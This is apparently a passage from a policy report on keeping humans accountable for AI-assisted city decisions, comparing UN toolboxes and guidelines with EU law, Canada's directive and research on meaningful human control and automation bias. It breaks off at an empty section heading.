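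The highest level of autonomy is much harder to reconcile with these conditions, which include provision for human override. Nobody can override a system at this level while it operates, and Geray's definition even allows it to formulate policy. He asks for the most rigorous testing at this level, and for legislation on liability and auditing. For systems that affect safety, rights, essential services or vulnerable people, he advises caution in moving towards high autonomy but does not rule it out. The toolbox's rule on meaningful human control, however, rules out using a system that nobody can override while it operates for any public decision.

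At the lowest level, Geray writes that direct human oversight "inherently" reduces operational risk and that liability rests entirely with the human operator. This treats any human oversight as if it were meaningful control. A caseworker with two minutes for each file would count as overseeing the system, and she would take all the blame for it even though she has no time to question it. Placing all liability on the operator also conflicts with Geray's own advice to assign responsibility clearly across public authorities, suppliers, operators, designers and oversight bodies.

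For most services, a city can still follow both publications if it keeps the colour, which depends on what is at stake, separate from the level of autonomy, which depends on who acts. Adaptive traffic signals are amber because they affect public safety, but a human controller can only supervise them. Housing allocation is also amber, and it is slow enough for an official to decide every case. Street lights that dim themselves on empty paths might be green and run within limits set by an engineer. The repairs agent needs two levels of autonomy, because it can book inspectors by itself within fixed rules, but a person has to decide anything that affects the tenancy.

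Human-out-of-the-loop is the exception, and a city that follows the toolbox should treat it as red for every public decision. U4SSC's descriptions of the toolbox and the guide don't mention each other, so cities have to settle such conflicts themselves. According to its disclaimer, the guide gives the author's opinions, which do not necessarily represent those of U4SSC's members. But the toolbox's working group is meant to reflect the common vision of the UN system, which is a good reason to follow the toolbox where the two disagree.

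## Earlier UN guidance and the laws that bind cities

Other UN texts on keeping people in charge of AI in cities came before the toolbox. U4SSC published principles in 2024, and UN-Habitat spent two years on international guidelines that it expected governments to approve in 2025, but they did not. Residents cannot enforce any of these texts. EU law gives residents some rights against a city that uses AI, but its most demanding rules for public services do not start until December 2027.

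### The 2024 principles

U4SSC issued its *Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* in February 2024, with case studies of Hong Kong, Dubai, Buenos Aires, Singapore and Copenhagen. The principle closest to the toolbox's aim of keeping people accountable is "human autonomy", under which people should decide how to design an AI system, what it can and cannot do, and when and how to intervene while it runs.

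U4SSC suggests several ways to do this. A city can specify at which points in a task, or under what conditions, a person must step in. It can require sufficient testing before deployment, and it can keep "the right and the capability to switch off" a system. A contract can give a benefits office the right to switch off its software, for example, but the office loses the capability if it lets its experienced caseworkers go.

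The same list weakens this principle by letting cities choose how autonomous a system should be, with "fully autonomous" among the options. This tension reappeared in the July 2026 guide to autonomous cities, whose author also led the work on the 2024 principles.

U4SSC also tells cities that they can limit impact assessments to systems that could have a high impact, because assessments take money and effort. That is reasonable for a town with a small staff, but somebody has to look at a system to tell whether its impact is high. The homelessness service that borrowed the city's transcription software would probably have skipped the assessment. A one-page screening of every use, followed by a full assessment where the answers are worrying, would mostly solve this problem with little money or effort.

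The document ends with U4SSC's four-step method for cities. A city records which principles, supporting resources and policies it already has, chooses the principles it wants, puts them into effect, and assesses the results. Each city decides which principles are important in its own context, so it can leave out human autonomy. The method is for adopting principles "as opposed to implementing AI solutions per se", so a city could complete all four steps without examining its benefit system. The toolbox's eight-step cycle instead follows a project, which is probably its most useful addition to the earlier text.

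### The guidelines that governments did not approve

UN-Habitat's guidelines began with a stronger mandate. On 9 June 2023, governments meeting in the UN-Habitat Assembly, the agency's highest decision-making body, adopted Resolution 2/1. France, Botswana, Germany, South Korea and Pakistan sponsored it, according to a UN-Habitat action plan (2024). The resolution, UN-Habitat's *International guidelines on people-centred smart cities* (2023), asks the agency's executive director to start work on guidelines, if funding allows, as a "non-binding framework" for national and local regulations, plans and strategies, and to bring them back to the Assembly for "consideration and possible approval". It mentions AI only in passing and does not ask for a toolbox.

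UN-Habitat then consulted 31 experts nominated by governments, who met every month from November 2023, and held 18 consultations with city officials, academics, companies, civil society and others. Its summary report, *Consultation Process*, puts the number of contributors at 810. Western Europe and the states the UN groups with it supplied the most participants, partly because several of the meetings took place there. Participants in the regional meetings asked for clear instructions on using AI, simpler language, and a tiered approach that would start with a few minimum actions for less prepared cities.

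The drafts may have become softer over time. The contents list of the October 2024 draft, UN-Habitat's *International Guidelines on People-Centred Smart Cities* (2024), has a section called "Principles and Duties". By 6 March 2025, the contents list of UN-Habitat's *International Guidelines on People-Centred Smart Cities* (2025) no longer included the word "duties", and the text set out principles and recommended actions. A change of heading proves little by itself, and governments had asked from the start for a non-binding text, which the word "duties" would not have suited.

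The official version, UN-Habitat's *Draft international guidelines on people-centred smart cities* (2025), followed on 17 March. It recommends that states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis". UN-Habitat's *Decisions adopted by the Executive Board at its first session of 2025* (2025) records that the Board, a smaller group of governments, took note of the draft later that month. UN-Habitat seems to have been confident that the guidelines would be adopted. In its invitation to a side event, *How to locally apply the principles and actions* (2025), it told participants that the Assembly would adopt them on 30 May.

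UN-Habitat's *Proceedings of the United Nations Habitat Assembly* (2025) reports that governments failed to agree in the preparatory committee, so a delegate from Ghana led informal talks during the two-day session in Nairobi, which 116 states attended. On the last afternoon, the president put forward a draft decision to approve the guidelines, then suspended the meeting so that negotiators could finish the text. When it resumed, Ghana reported that they had not reached consensus. Instead of approving the guidelines, the Assembly "took note" of the executive director's presentation of the draft, wording that records that governments heard the presentation but does not commit them to anything.

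The proceedings don't record what divided them. Earlier that afternoon the United States had forced a vote on UN-Habitat's strategic plan, which passed by 105 to 2 with one abstention. The US delegate objected to the plan's links with the 2030 Agenda, the UN programme that contains the Sustainable Development Goals, and called the agenda "soft global governance". The draft guidelines are also based on the agenda, so the same objection may have counted against them, but the proceedings record no link between the two disputes. The vote on the plan shows that the Assembly could have voted on the guidelines as well, but nobody put them to a vote.

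The Executive Board did not approve the guidelines later in the year either. UN-Habitat's *Decisions adopted by the Executive Board at its third session of 2025* (2025) covers budgets, the strategic plan and reconstruction in war zones, but not the guidelines. UN-Habitat's (2026) April 2026 slides on its work under Resolution 2/1 list an agreement with ITU to collaborate on people-centred smart cities. Seven months later, the two agencies issued the toolbox.

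The toolbox very likely continues the work on the guidelines. The draft guidelines call for regular updates, "cognizant of the fast-evolving pace of technology and digital transformation", and U4SSC uses the same words about reviewing the toolbox. The working group's aims of fair access and lifelong education also come almost directly from the 2023 resolution. Governments did not request the toolbox or approve the guidelines behind it, but this is not improper, because agencies can publish advice without a vote.

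At the end of the consultations, experts urged UN-Habitat to make sure that the guidelines would not remain "an agreed paper" and would lead to practical action through tools and training. In the end, governments did not agree on the guidelines. UN-Habitat had already partly met the experts' request with *A Step-by-Step Guide for a People-Centred Smart City Strategy* (2025), a 51-page playbook that offers a five-phase method, templates and case studies. The playbook covers a city's whole digital strategy, while the toolbox deals with individual AI projects.

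### What the toolbox changes for residents

The three texts use increasingly demanding language about human involvement in decisions. The 2024 principles let a city choose the points at which people intervene. The draft guidelines call for the "systematic use of human oversight". The toolbox calls for meaningful human control, a stricter standard than oversight.

The draft guidelines address accountability fairly well. UN-Habitat encourages local governments to define clear roles for managing digital technology, maintain accountability, and appoint a unit to oversee smart-city projects. However, such a unit can coordinate projects without being answerable for any particular decision. The ITU toolbox comes closer to what a wrongly flagged applicant needs because it has cities ask who is accountable for each AI application's decisions.

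The 2024 principles provide for a working off switch, and the toolbox adds the political permission to use it. None of the actions the draft guidelines recommend to governments covers withdrawing a harmful system. All three texts let the city decide how badly a system must fail before it is stopped, so an official who wants to keep a failing system can always say it hasn't reached that point.

The toolbox improves most on the draft guidelines in its handling of complaints. UN-Habitat included redress among the guidelines' principles, but it assigned the task of providing "effective remedy" to "relevant stakeholders", such as companies and civil society, rather than to local governments. The shop owner would have had trouble telling who that meant. Under the toolbox, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, the city itself should get complaints to someone with authority to act. The draft guidelines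 offer residents more in one respect, since they encourage local governments to let people "opt in or out of digital services".

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is a 2024 EU regulation that applies directly in all member states, including to their cities. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, such as housing assistance, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. Software that flags benefit applications is therefore very probably high-risk. A supplier can sometimes avoid this classification by showing that a system does only minor preparatory work, but not if the system profiles individuals, as a risk score for applicants does.

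Article 14 mainly binds the company that supplies the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows it is wrong.

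Article 26 binds the organisation that uses the system, here the city. The city must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. These duties closely match understanding and authority, two of the three conditions for meaningful human control. The article does not mention the third, time, though a court might decide that a caseworker with two minutes for each file lacks "necessary support". The city must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. Public authorities must also register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, and may not use a system that the supplier should have registered but didn't.

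Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment describes how and how often the city will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the city will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The city then notifies the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems.

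The toolbox is reportedly stricter than the law here, because Article 27 requires neither independent review nor consultation with affected groups. The article also exempts critical infrastructure, such as safety systems for road traffic and the water supply, from the assessment.

Article 86 matters most to someone who has already lost a benefit. It lets a person seriously affected by a decision demand a clear explanation of the decision's main elements and of the part a high-risk system played in it. People can also complain to the market authority under Article 85, but that authority supervises the system and does not reopen the applicant's file.

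These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers amended the Act earlier that year and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk category, so residents cannot count on it before the new dates. For systems already on the market, public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A city that installed benefit software in 2025 and has not changed its design could run it for years before these rules apply.

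Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. Since August 2026 suppliers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The shop owner who asks a chatbot about a permit will therefore know that software wrote the answer, but the Act does not give her a right to a correct answer.

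### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The applicant has some protections before 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and national or EU laws that authorise such decisions and include suitable safeguards. The exception for authorising laws is usually the relevant one for a city.

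Organisations can try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision, so that it is no longer "solely" automated. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges were concerned that otherwise neither company would owe her the protection of Article 22.

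A benefits office could be in a similar position. If its caseworkers stop payments almost every time the software gives a high score, the applicant can argue that the score was the real decision. The log of how often staff depart from the software would then also be evidence in court. The argument is weaker if a flag only leads to a phone call, because the applicant must show a significant effect. The Court gave no figure for how often people must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it, so national courts will have to decide case by case.

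A second judgment, from February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused an Austrian woman a contract based on an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to process her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. A city would have to provide the same kind of explanation for a score, even if its supplier refused to explain it.

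People can take a breach of the GDPR to the data protection authority or to court, and can claim compensation for damage. For the city systems discussed so far, EU law leaves residents in very different positions:

| City system | Main duties under EU law | What a resident can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on permits | People must know it is a machine | Little beyond ordinary national law on wrong official advice |
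| Ranking of road repairs | None of the high-risk duties, as a rule | The usual ways to challenge a council's spending decisions |
| Safety-related control of traffic signals | Human oversight from December 2027, but no fundamental-rights assessment | A complaint to the market authority |
| Flags on benefit applications | GDPR now; oversight, notice and assessment from December 2027 | Article 22 rights if the score in effect decides; later, an explanation of the system's role |

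### Canada's rules for its own departments

A government can also bind itself without passing a law. Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and made it compulsory for new systems from April 2020. The directive applies when federal departments use software to make or support administrative decisions about people or businesses.

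Before using such a system, a department answers a standard questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the result. The answers place the system on one of four levels based on its effects, which range from brief and reversible to irreversible. The software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Departments must also explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the outcome. This avoids the circularity in U4SSC's 2024 advice, because every system within the directive's scope goes through the questionnaire and the answers determine how much more the department must do.

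The directive covers only federal bodies, so it does not bind Toronto or Montreal. It is an instruction from the government to its own departments, so a person who has lost a benefit will generally have to ask a court to review the decision rather than simply sue over a missing assessment. The Treasury Board can discipline a department that disobeys, a power U4SSC does not have over cities. A large city could issue a similar order to its own departments without waiting for a national law.

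### The case for and against voluntary guidance

The best argument for the toolbox is that cities outside the EU can use it. The AI Act covers the 27 EU countries, but an official in Bonao who has to judge a supplier's offer next month can use the toolbox now. It also fills gaps inside the EU, where the Act's high-risk duties don't protect the residents whose street came last in the repair ranking, and no article requires a city to check whether it needs software before buying it.

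Guidance can also vary with a city's capacity, as participants in the regional consultations asked, and U4SSC can revise it without amending a treaty or statute. A binding global rule is not a realistic alternative at present. Governments could not reach consensus in Nairobi even on a non-binding text, and they seem unlikely to accept one with penalties.

The objection is that advice works best on the cities that need it least. A city with a careful data office will read the toolbox and improve its procedures, but a city that bought a benefit-scoring system to save money, and would rather not know how many people the system wrongly flags, can put the toolbox on its website and change nothing. The UN name might even help that city, since residents could take it as a sign that somebody has checked the system. When the system harms someone, the toolbox doesn't give that person a right to a hearing,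 a deadline or compensation.

Binding law is weaker than this contrast suggests. Each EU country decides how far regulators can fine public authorities under the AI Act and the GDPR, so in some countries a city may face no fine at all. Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months before they had applied. Residents can use their rights under either law only if they know a machine was involved and have the time and money to pursue the matter, which is hard for someone whose rent support has just stopped.

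On balance, the toolbox is useful preparation. A European city that follows it in 2026 will have done much of the work for Articles 26 and 27 before they apply, and a city elsewhere gets a set of questions that its own law may never require it to answer. But the toolbox is a poor substitute for rights where the city decides on someone's income or home. In those services, a council should first turn the advice on complaints into a local rule, if it has the power. The rule should give the applicant a named official who must reconsider the case within a fixed number of days, and the right to go to a court or ombudsman if the official does not.

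## Arguments over whether an official can answer for AI-assisted decisions

Naming an official does little to help a refused applicant if that official cannot explain the refusal. Whether anyone can explain it depends partly on the software and partly on what it means to answer for a decision, a question philosophers and scholars of public administration had studied long before the UN wrote its toolbox.

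### Who has to explain a refused benefit

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can question him and pass judgment, and he may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a court, an auditor, an elected council or a professional body. Publishing its reasons makes a city transparent, but to be accountable it must also answer questions about them.

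Under this definition no machine can be accountable. Software can list the factors behind a score, but it cannot justify using them, and punishing it would be pointless. The promise that people "rather than machines" will remain accountable therefore guards against something that cannot happen. The real dangers are that nobody answers for a decision, or that the wrong person does. One question ITU wants cities to consider about an AI application is "Who is accountable for its decisions?" This wording obscures those dangers by implying that the application makes the decisions.

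Take an invented case. A woman applies for rent support, and software gives her application a high risk score. A caseworker asks for three more bank statements. The woman is in hospital and misses the deadline, so the caseworker refuses the application. At least four parties contributed to this result, and each can explain a different part of it:

| Actor | Can explain | Usually cannot explain | Forum |
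|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | What she read and why she refused | Why the score was high | Her supervisor or an appeals body |
| Head of benefits | Which scores lead to an investigation, and how long staff have for each file | How the model weighs one fact against another | The city manager, the auditor or a court |
| Council that approved the purchase | Why the city uses the software | Anything about this applicant | Voters |
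| Supplier | How it built and tested the model | Why the city acted on the score | The city, as far as the contract allows |

The applicant can demand reasons, but she cannot judge or punish anyone, so she is not one of the forums. She needs an appeals body, an ombudsman or a court to judge or punish on her behalf.

Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. One solution Bovens discusses is hierarchical accountability, in which the person at the top answers to the outside world for everything and then calls subordinates to account internally. That suits the applicant, who has to find only one person. But the head of benefits can answer for everything only if she can get the explanations she lacks, including the supplier's. In its 2024 principles, U4SSC called it "desirable" to keep, for AI, the mechanisms that let people question and remedy inaccurate results, which is weak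 wording when someone is about to lose her home.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame when some machines cause harm. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. When an ordinary machine causes harm, either the operator misused it or the manufacturer built it badly. A learning machine takes its behaviour from data, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict everything it will do, and it would be unfair to blame them for a result they could not foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

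The model in the benefits office might have learned to rate people as risky if they have moved house three times in two years. Nobody wrote that rule or considered that the woman might have moved to escape a violent partner.

The responsibility gap is narrower in city government than Matthias's argument suggests. Many scoring models stop learning before they go into service, so a city can test them on past cases and estimate how many future applicants they will get wrong, though not which ones. If the head of benefits learns that 30 of every 100 people flagged will have done nothing wrong, and switches the system on anyway, she has made a decision that she can explain and may lose her job over. The argument applies more strongly to systems that keep learning in use and to AI agents that choose their own steps.

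Matthias was also concerned with whether blame is fair, but public accountability doesn't always depend on that. Heads of department answer for mistakes by staff they have never met because the post carries that duty. A city can give the same duty to the office that runs a scoring system, but this doesn't ensure that anyone can explain a score. The head of benefits can apologise, reverse the refusal and even resign, and the woman who was refused benefits may still not know why her score was high.

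### Two conditions for meaningful human control

ITU's rule does not define "meaningful", and this omission is common in the field. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance texts and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be meaningful. None of those seven defines the word precisely.

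The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system, including the staff and procedures around the software, responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts of the situation. Most people would agree that a patient in hospital should not lose her rent support over a late letter. If the caseworker can record the hospital stay and extend the deadline, the system tracks that reason. If the file closes automatically on day 14, the system doesn't track it, no matter how many officials sign the refusal. Tracking doesn't require a person to approve each action. For example, traffic signals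 that automatically change to let ambulances through respond to a good human reason.

Tracing means being able to follow the outcome back to at least one person, involved in the system's design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A director who signs for software she has never seen tested lacks the required understanding. An engineer at the supplier may know the model well but still not qualify if they regard its effects as the city's business.

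The toolbox's published wording only partly meets the tracking and tracing conditions. The rule about beginning with the urban problem helps with tracking, because officials have to state their reasons before they choose a product, but it does not require the finished system to respond to those reasons. ITU's question about who is accountable covers part of tracing by identifying a person, but it does not establish that the person understands the system.

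The three conditions that MoveTheNeedle.news gives (understanding, time and authority) partly fill this gap. Understanding is part of tracing, while time and authority give a caseworker the chance to bring in a reason that the software missed. The policies in Green's survey also suggest that officials should weigh all the relevant information and not simply depend on the algorithm. Similarly, Ombudsman Malta's *Council of Europe publishes manual on human rights and artificial intelligence* reports that the manual expects officials to retain meaningful control and to have enough training to challenge AI outputs.

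A city could turn the philosophers' conditions into a test by listing, before it launches a service, five or six facts that ought to change a decision, such as a hospital stay or a recent bereavement. Staff would then run invented applications containing those facts through the whole process, including both the software and the caseworkers. If the outcomes don't change, the city has no meaningful control over that service, whatever it has written in its template.

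### How the supervisor ends up with the blame

Green doubts that even well-designed human oversight does what policymakers want. He uses the term to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, which is narrower than the UN's idea of control over a whole project. His first objection is that people are bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes, a claim that depends on the experiments in the next section. His second objection, which would hold even if people were good at this, is that a rule requiring human oversight makes a doubtful system look safe and moves responsibility from the leaders and suppliers who chose the system to the staff who work with it.

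According to Green, Austria's public employment service justified using an algorithm to decide what help job seekers receive by saying it was objective and precise. When critics objected, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. In this way, an agency can take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame staff for its failures.

Something similar happened in Detroit after police wrongfully arrested a Black man whom a facial recognition system had matched to the wrong picture. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department had adopted it despite considerable opposition. In Bovens's terms, the chief acted as the forum for his detective's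 conduct, but he should also have been an actor and explained to someone else why the police had the system at all.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, and much of the blame still fell on the operators.

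A benefits office can create a crumple zone without anyone intending it. Suppose three caseworkers have 390 hours a month between them to review flagged files. If the head of benefits sets the threshold so that the software flags 1,000 files, they have about 23 minutes for each. If she lowers it and the software flags 3,000, they have less than eight. They will probably miss more errors, and each missed error will have a caseworker's name on it even though the head of benefits set the threshold.

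Elish's cases are mostly accidents that led to public investigations, and her claim fits those best. A wrongly refused benefit attracts less attention, and often no one investigates, so no one takes the blame, not even the caseworker. Green's point about leaders doesn't mean that frontline staff have no responsibility, and he accepts that the Detroit investigators could have been more thorough. Blaming one person doesn't require blaming another less, so a city can hold the caseworker to account for ignoring a hospital letter and the head of benefits for giving her eight minutes to read it.

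Green also finds a contradiction in the reasoning behind many oversight rules. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any decision, and that if it does change decisions, the judge's discretion has not prevented its influence. This argument is convincing for scores meant to improve judgment, but less so for software that only saves time, since a program that sorts post can be useful without changing any decision. A city should therefore state in writing whether it is buying software to improve judgment or only to save time.

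His argument also complicates the use of override rates as evidence. A caseworker who often departs from the software may be adding mistakes, so an auditor has to follow up a sample of cases in both directions to find out whether the departures were right. If a system is acceptable only because officials constantly overrule it, Green argues that the agency should repair it or stop using it.

### Moving the decision up to the institution

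Green proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight, as an alternative to banning all algorithms or leaving them unsupervised. First, an agency must justify in writing using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The agency then publishes the justification, and it may not use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process has approved it.

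Under this scheme, the people who choose the system must explain their choice before anyone is harmed. The toolbox, as MoveTheNeedle.news describes it, partly meets this requirement through impact assessments, independent review and consultation for high-impact uses. But it does not require anyone to show that the caseworker's review catches errors, or let the people consulted stop the project.

Institutional oversight has its own difficulties. Evidence that a review procedure works is hard to get before anyone has tried it, and a small town can't run a proper study. Testing the procedure on closed cases, where the result affects nobody, would be a reasonable compromise. Democratic approval is also a weak safeguard for unpopular minorities. A council could approve a harsh system for detecting benefit fraud because most voters don't expect it to flag them. Green's first stage addresses this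 in principle by barring agencies from adopting algorithms that violate fundamental rights, but somebody independent of the council would have to enforce the ban.

Cities already have institutions that could do this work, and a city that relies only on the caseworker leaves most of its options unused. Vidal D'Oleo lists external and independent oversight bodies, audits and inspections, and procurement conditions, alongside human oversight and appeals, as types of policy that cities have used to govern AI.

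The AI Now Institute, which wants local governments to avoid AI for critical decisions, also objects to what agencies use it for. It argues that suppliers promise efficiency or savings, but agencies overwhelmingly use algorithms to reduce people's access to essentials such as healthcare and unemployment assistance. An official could answer for a system that works as planned even if the plan is to cut off people who need help.

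Its statement that harm persists despite the best mitigation rests on one cited example, Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system for screening welfare applications. A serious failure by a careful city is a strong warning, but it doesn't show that every such system must fail. Human decisions are also poor in some offices. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make certain predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, even though many of those in use are error-prone and biased. If a city refuses the software, the applicant still depends on a caseworker who may be prejudiced or exhausted, although that caseworker can at least give her own reasons.

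Where agencies do use AI, the institute wants them to tell people afterwards which parts of a decision involved it, how it affected the result, and what personal data it used and produced. People could then correct the data and appeal to a human reviewer. Green is sceptical of relying on such appeals because they put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and the reviewer may be no better at judging the algorithm than the first official was. An appeal is far more useful when it depends on a fact that a person can check, like a hospital stay, than when the reviewer has to reassess a prediction.

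The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* takes a position between those of the toolbox and AI Now. It is a memo for US state governments, but its approach would also work for a large city. Before using AI, an agency would need evidence that the public benefit substantially outweighed the potential harm. Its impact assessment would have to consider alternatives and whether meaningful human oversight is feasible. The agency would evaluate the system within two years and stop using it if the benefits no longer substantially outweighed the harm. The memo rules out some uses in advance, including social scoring and predictive policing.

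These positions differ mainly in who has to prove what. AI Now rules out AI for critical decisions from the start. Green and the Federation put the burden of proof on the agency that wants the system. ITU's rule on refusing AI puts it on nobody. A council could fix that by adding a sentence to its own rules that bars any high-impact system from going live unless the department has shown that it does more good than the alternatives.

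Refusal can also be cheaper. According to the Federation, Michigan bought an automated system for detecting unemployment fraud for $47 million and abandoned it after its false positive rate turned out to be 93%. The state paid another $20 million to settle a civil rights lawsuit and $78 million for a replacement, bringing the total to $145 million.

### Where an official's discretion goes

Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, are more optimistic about officials who work with AI. They think AI redistributes officials' discretion (their freedom to choose among permissible decisions) across frontline staff, managers, technical experts and residents, rather than simply removing it. When software takes over routine checks, people can use their judgment on exceptions and difficult cases.

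In the Swedish municipality of Mölndal, software handles routine eligibility checks for social assistance. Caseworkers helped design and adjust its rules, so they can probably explain them. In Denmark, caseworkers who received predictions of long-term unemployment discussed borderline cases with each other before deciding how to interpret the scores. Goldsmith and Yang call this kind of accountability professional, meaning that people answer to their peers and to the standards of their work. They distinguish it from political accountability to superiors and participatory accountability to residents.

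More of one kind of accountability can mean less of another. Digital dashboards gave commanders in Brazil's environmental police a much clearer view of patrols, but officers then gave more weight to what the dashboards measured, such as the frequency of patrols, and less to their own judgment of the situation. A benefits manager with a dashboard of files closed per hour could have the same effect on caseworkers, making them more accountable to her but less attentive to the woman in hospital.

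The evidence for the optimistic view is thin. Goldsmith and Yang offer a conceptual argument with selected examples, and some of the software they describe follows fixed rules rather than learning from data, which makes it much easier to explain. Their examples show officials keeping their discretion, but Green objects that officials often use that discretion badly. Goldsmith and Yang also report that Danish caseworkers said the scores drew attention towards "easier" clients, and that Spanish inspectors using a system that warns of irregularities in public contracts had trouble interpreting its logic and were unsure who was responsible.

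Still, the idea of redistribution helps decide who should answer for what. If the threshold for an investigation was once left to the caseworker's judgment and is now a software setting, the manager who controls that setting should answer for it. A city could list every choice that affects the applicant, such as the data, the threshold, the deadline and the final refusal, and record who can change each one. The supplier is probably responsible for any choice that nobody in the city can change.

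### When a supplier holds the model and the data

When a city buys a system from a company, the city still answers to the applicant's appeals body, and the supplier also answers to the city. The applicant usually has no contract with the supplier, so she can learn about the model only through the city, and she can't get an explanation if the city can't.

Even then, the city can still account for why it bought the system, what tests it ran, what it did with the score and who made the final decision. If staff have permission to run tests, they can also test a model they cannot open by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ in one respect, such as the number of recent moves, and comparing the scores. To find out whether the model wrongly flags some groups more than others, the city also needs its own records of past scores and of what investigators later found. If only the supplier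 has those records, the city has to rely on the supplier's figure for the error rate.

Without access to the model, the city cannot explain how it produced an individual score, and it may not notice when an update changes the results. Pitt Cyber's *Procuring Public Sector AI*, a study of how US city governments buy AI, describes the technology as opaque even to experts and notes that buyers lack standard guidelines for evaluating it. It also reports that suppliers increasingly use AI to carry out the work in their contracts. The toolbox's first question is whether to use AI at all, which comes too late if a supplier has already started using it. For example, a city might hire a firm to check the documents of people who apply for rent support, and two years later the firm might start using AI to pick out suspicious bank statements. Nobody at city hall would have decided to adopt AI, so nobody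 would have classified its risk or assigned an official to supervise it.

For the same reason, European cities worry about depending on a few large technology companies. Pieter-Jan Pauwels, who manages the AI programme at District09 in Ghent, told Cities Today that cities should consider who controls a tool and how the administration remains accountable, as well as what the tool can do. Building software in-house would give a city more control, but few towns can afford it. The Spanish inspectors' experience also suggests that access to IT staff isn't enough to make a model understandable.

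For most cities, then, how much accountability they keep depends on the contract, and Bovens's definition is a good guide to what it should contain. To get an explanation, the city needs documentation, a record of each score, and notice before the supplier changes the model or starts using AI in an existing service. To ask questions, it needs the right to run its own tests and to have the supplier's experts answer an auditor or an appeals body. The Federation of American Scientists advises governments not to let claims of trade secrecy prevent a meaningful review, and a confidential inspection can usually protect legitimate secrets. To impose consequences, the city needs penalties and the right to leave with its data in a usable form.

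A city can get these terms more easily before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale. A small town has less bargaining power than Barcelona, but it can buy jointly with its neighbours or copy a larger city's clauses. If a supplier of benefit software still refuses, the city should not buy the product, because the head of benefits would be unable to answer for decisions about people's income and homes.

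## Experiments on people who decide with algorithmic advice

Green's first objection to human oversight was that people are bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. If he is right, a city caseworker with full authority to overrule a score will still let wrong scores through. Researchers can test this more easily in an experiment than in an office, because in an experiment they know the right answer and choose when the advice is wrong.

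A common explanation for missed errors is automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is evidence of it in aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis, but its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, and either mistake can cause an applicant to lose rent support.

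### Benefits caseworkers with a chatbot

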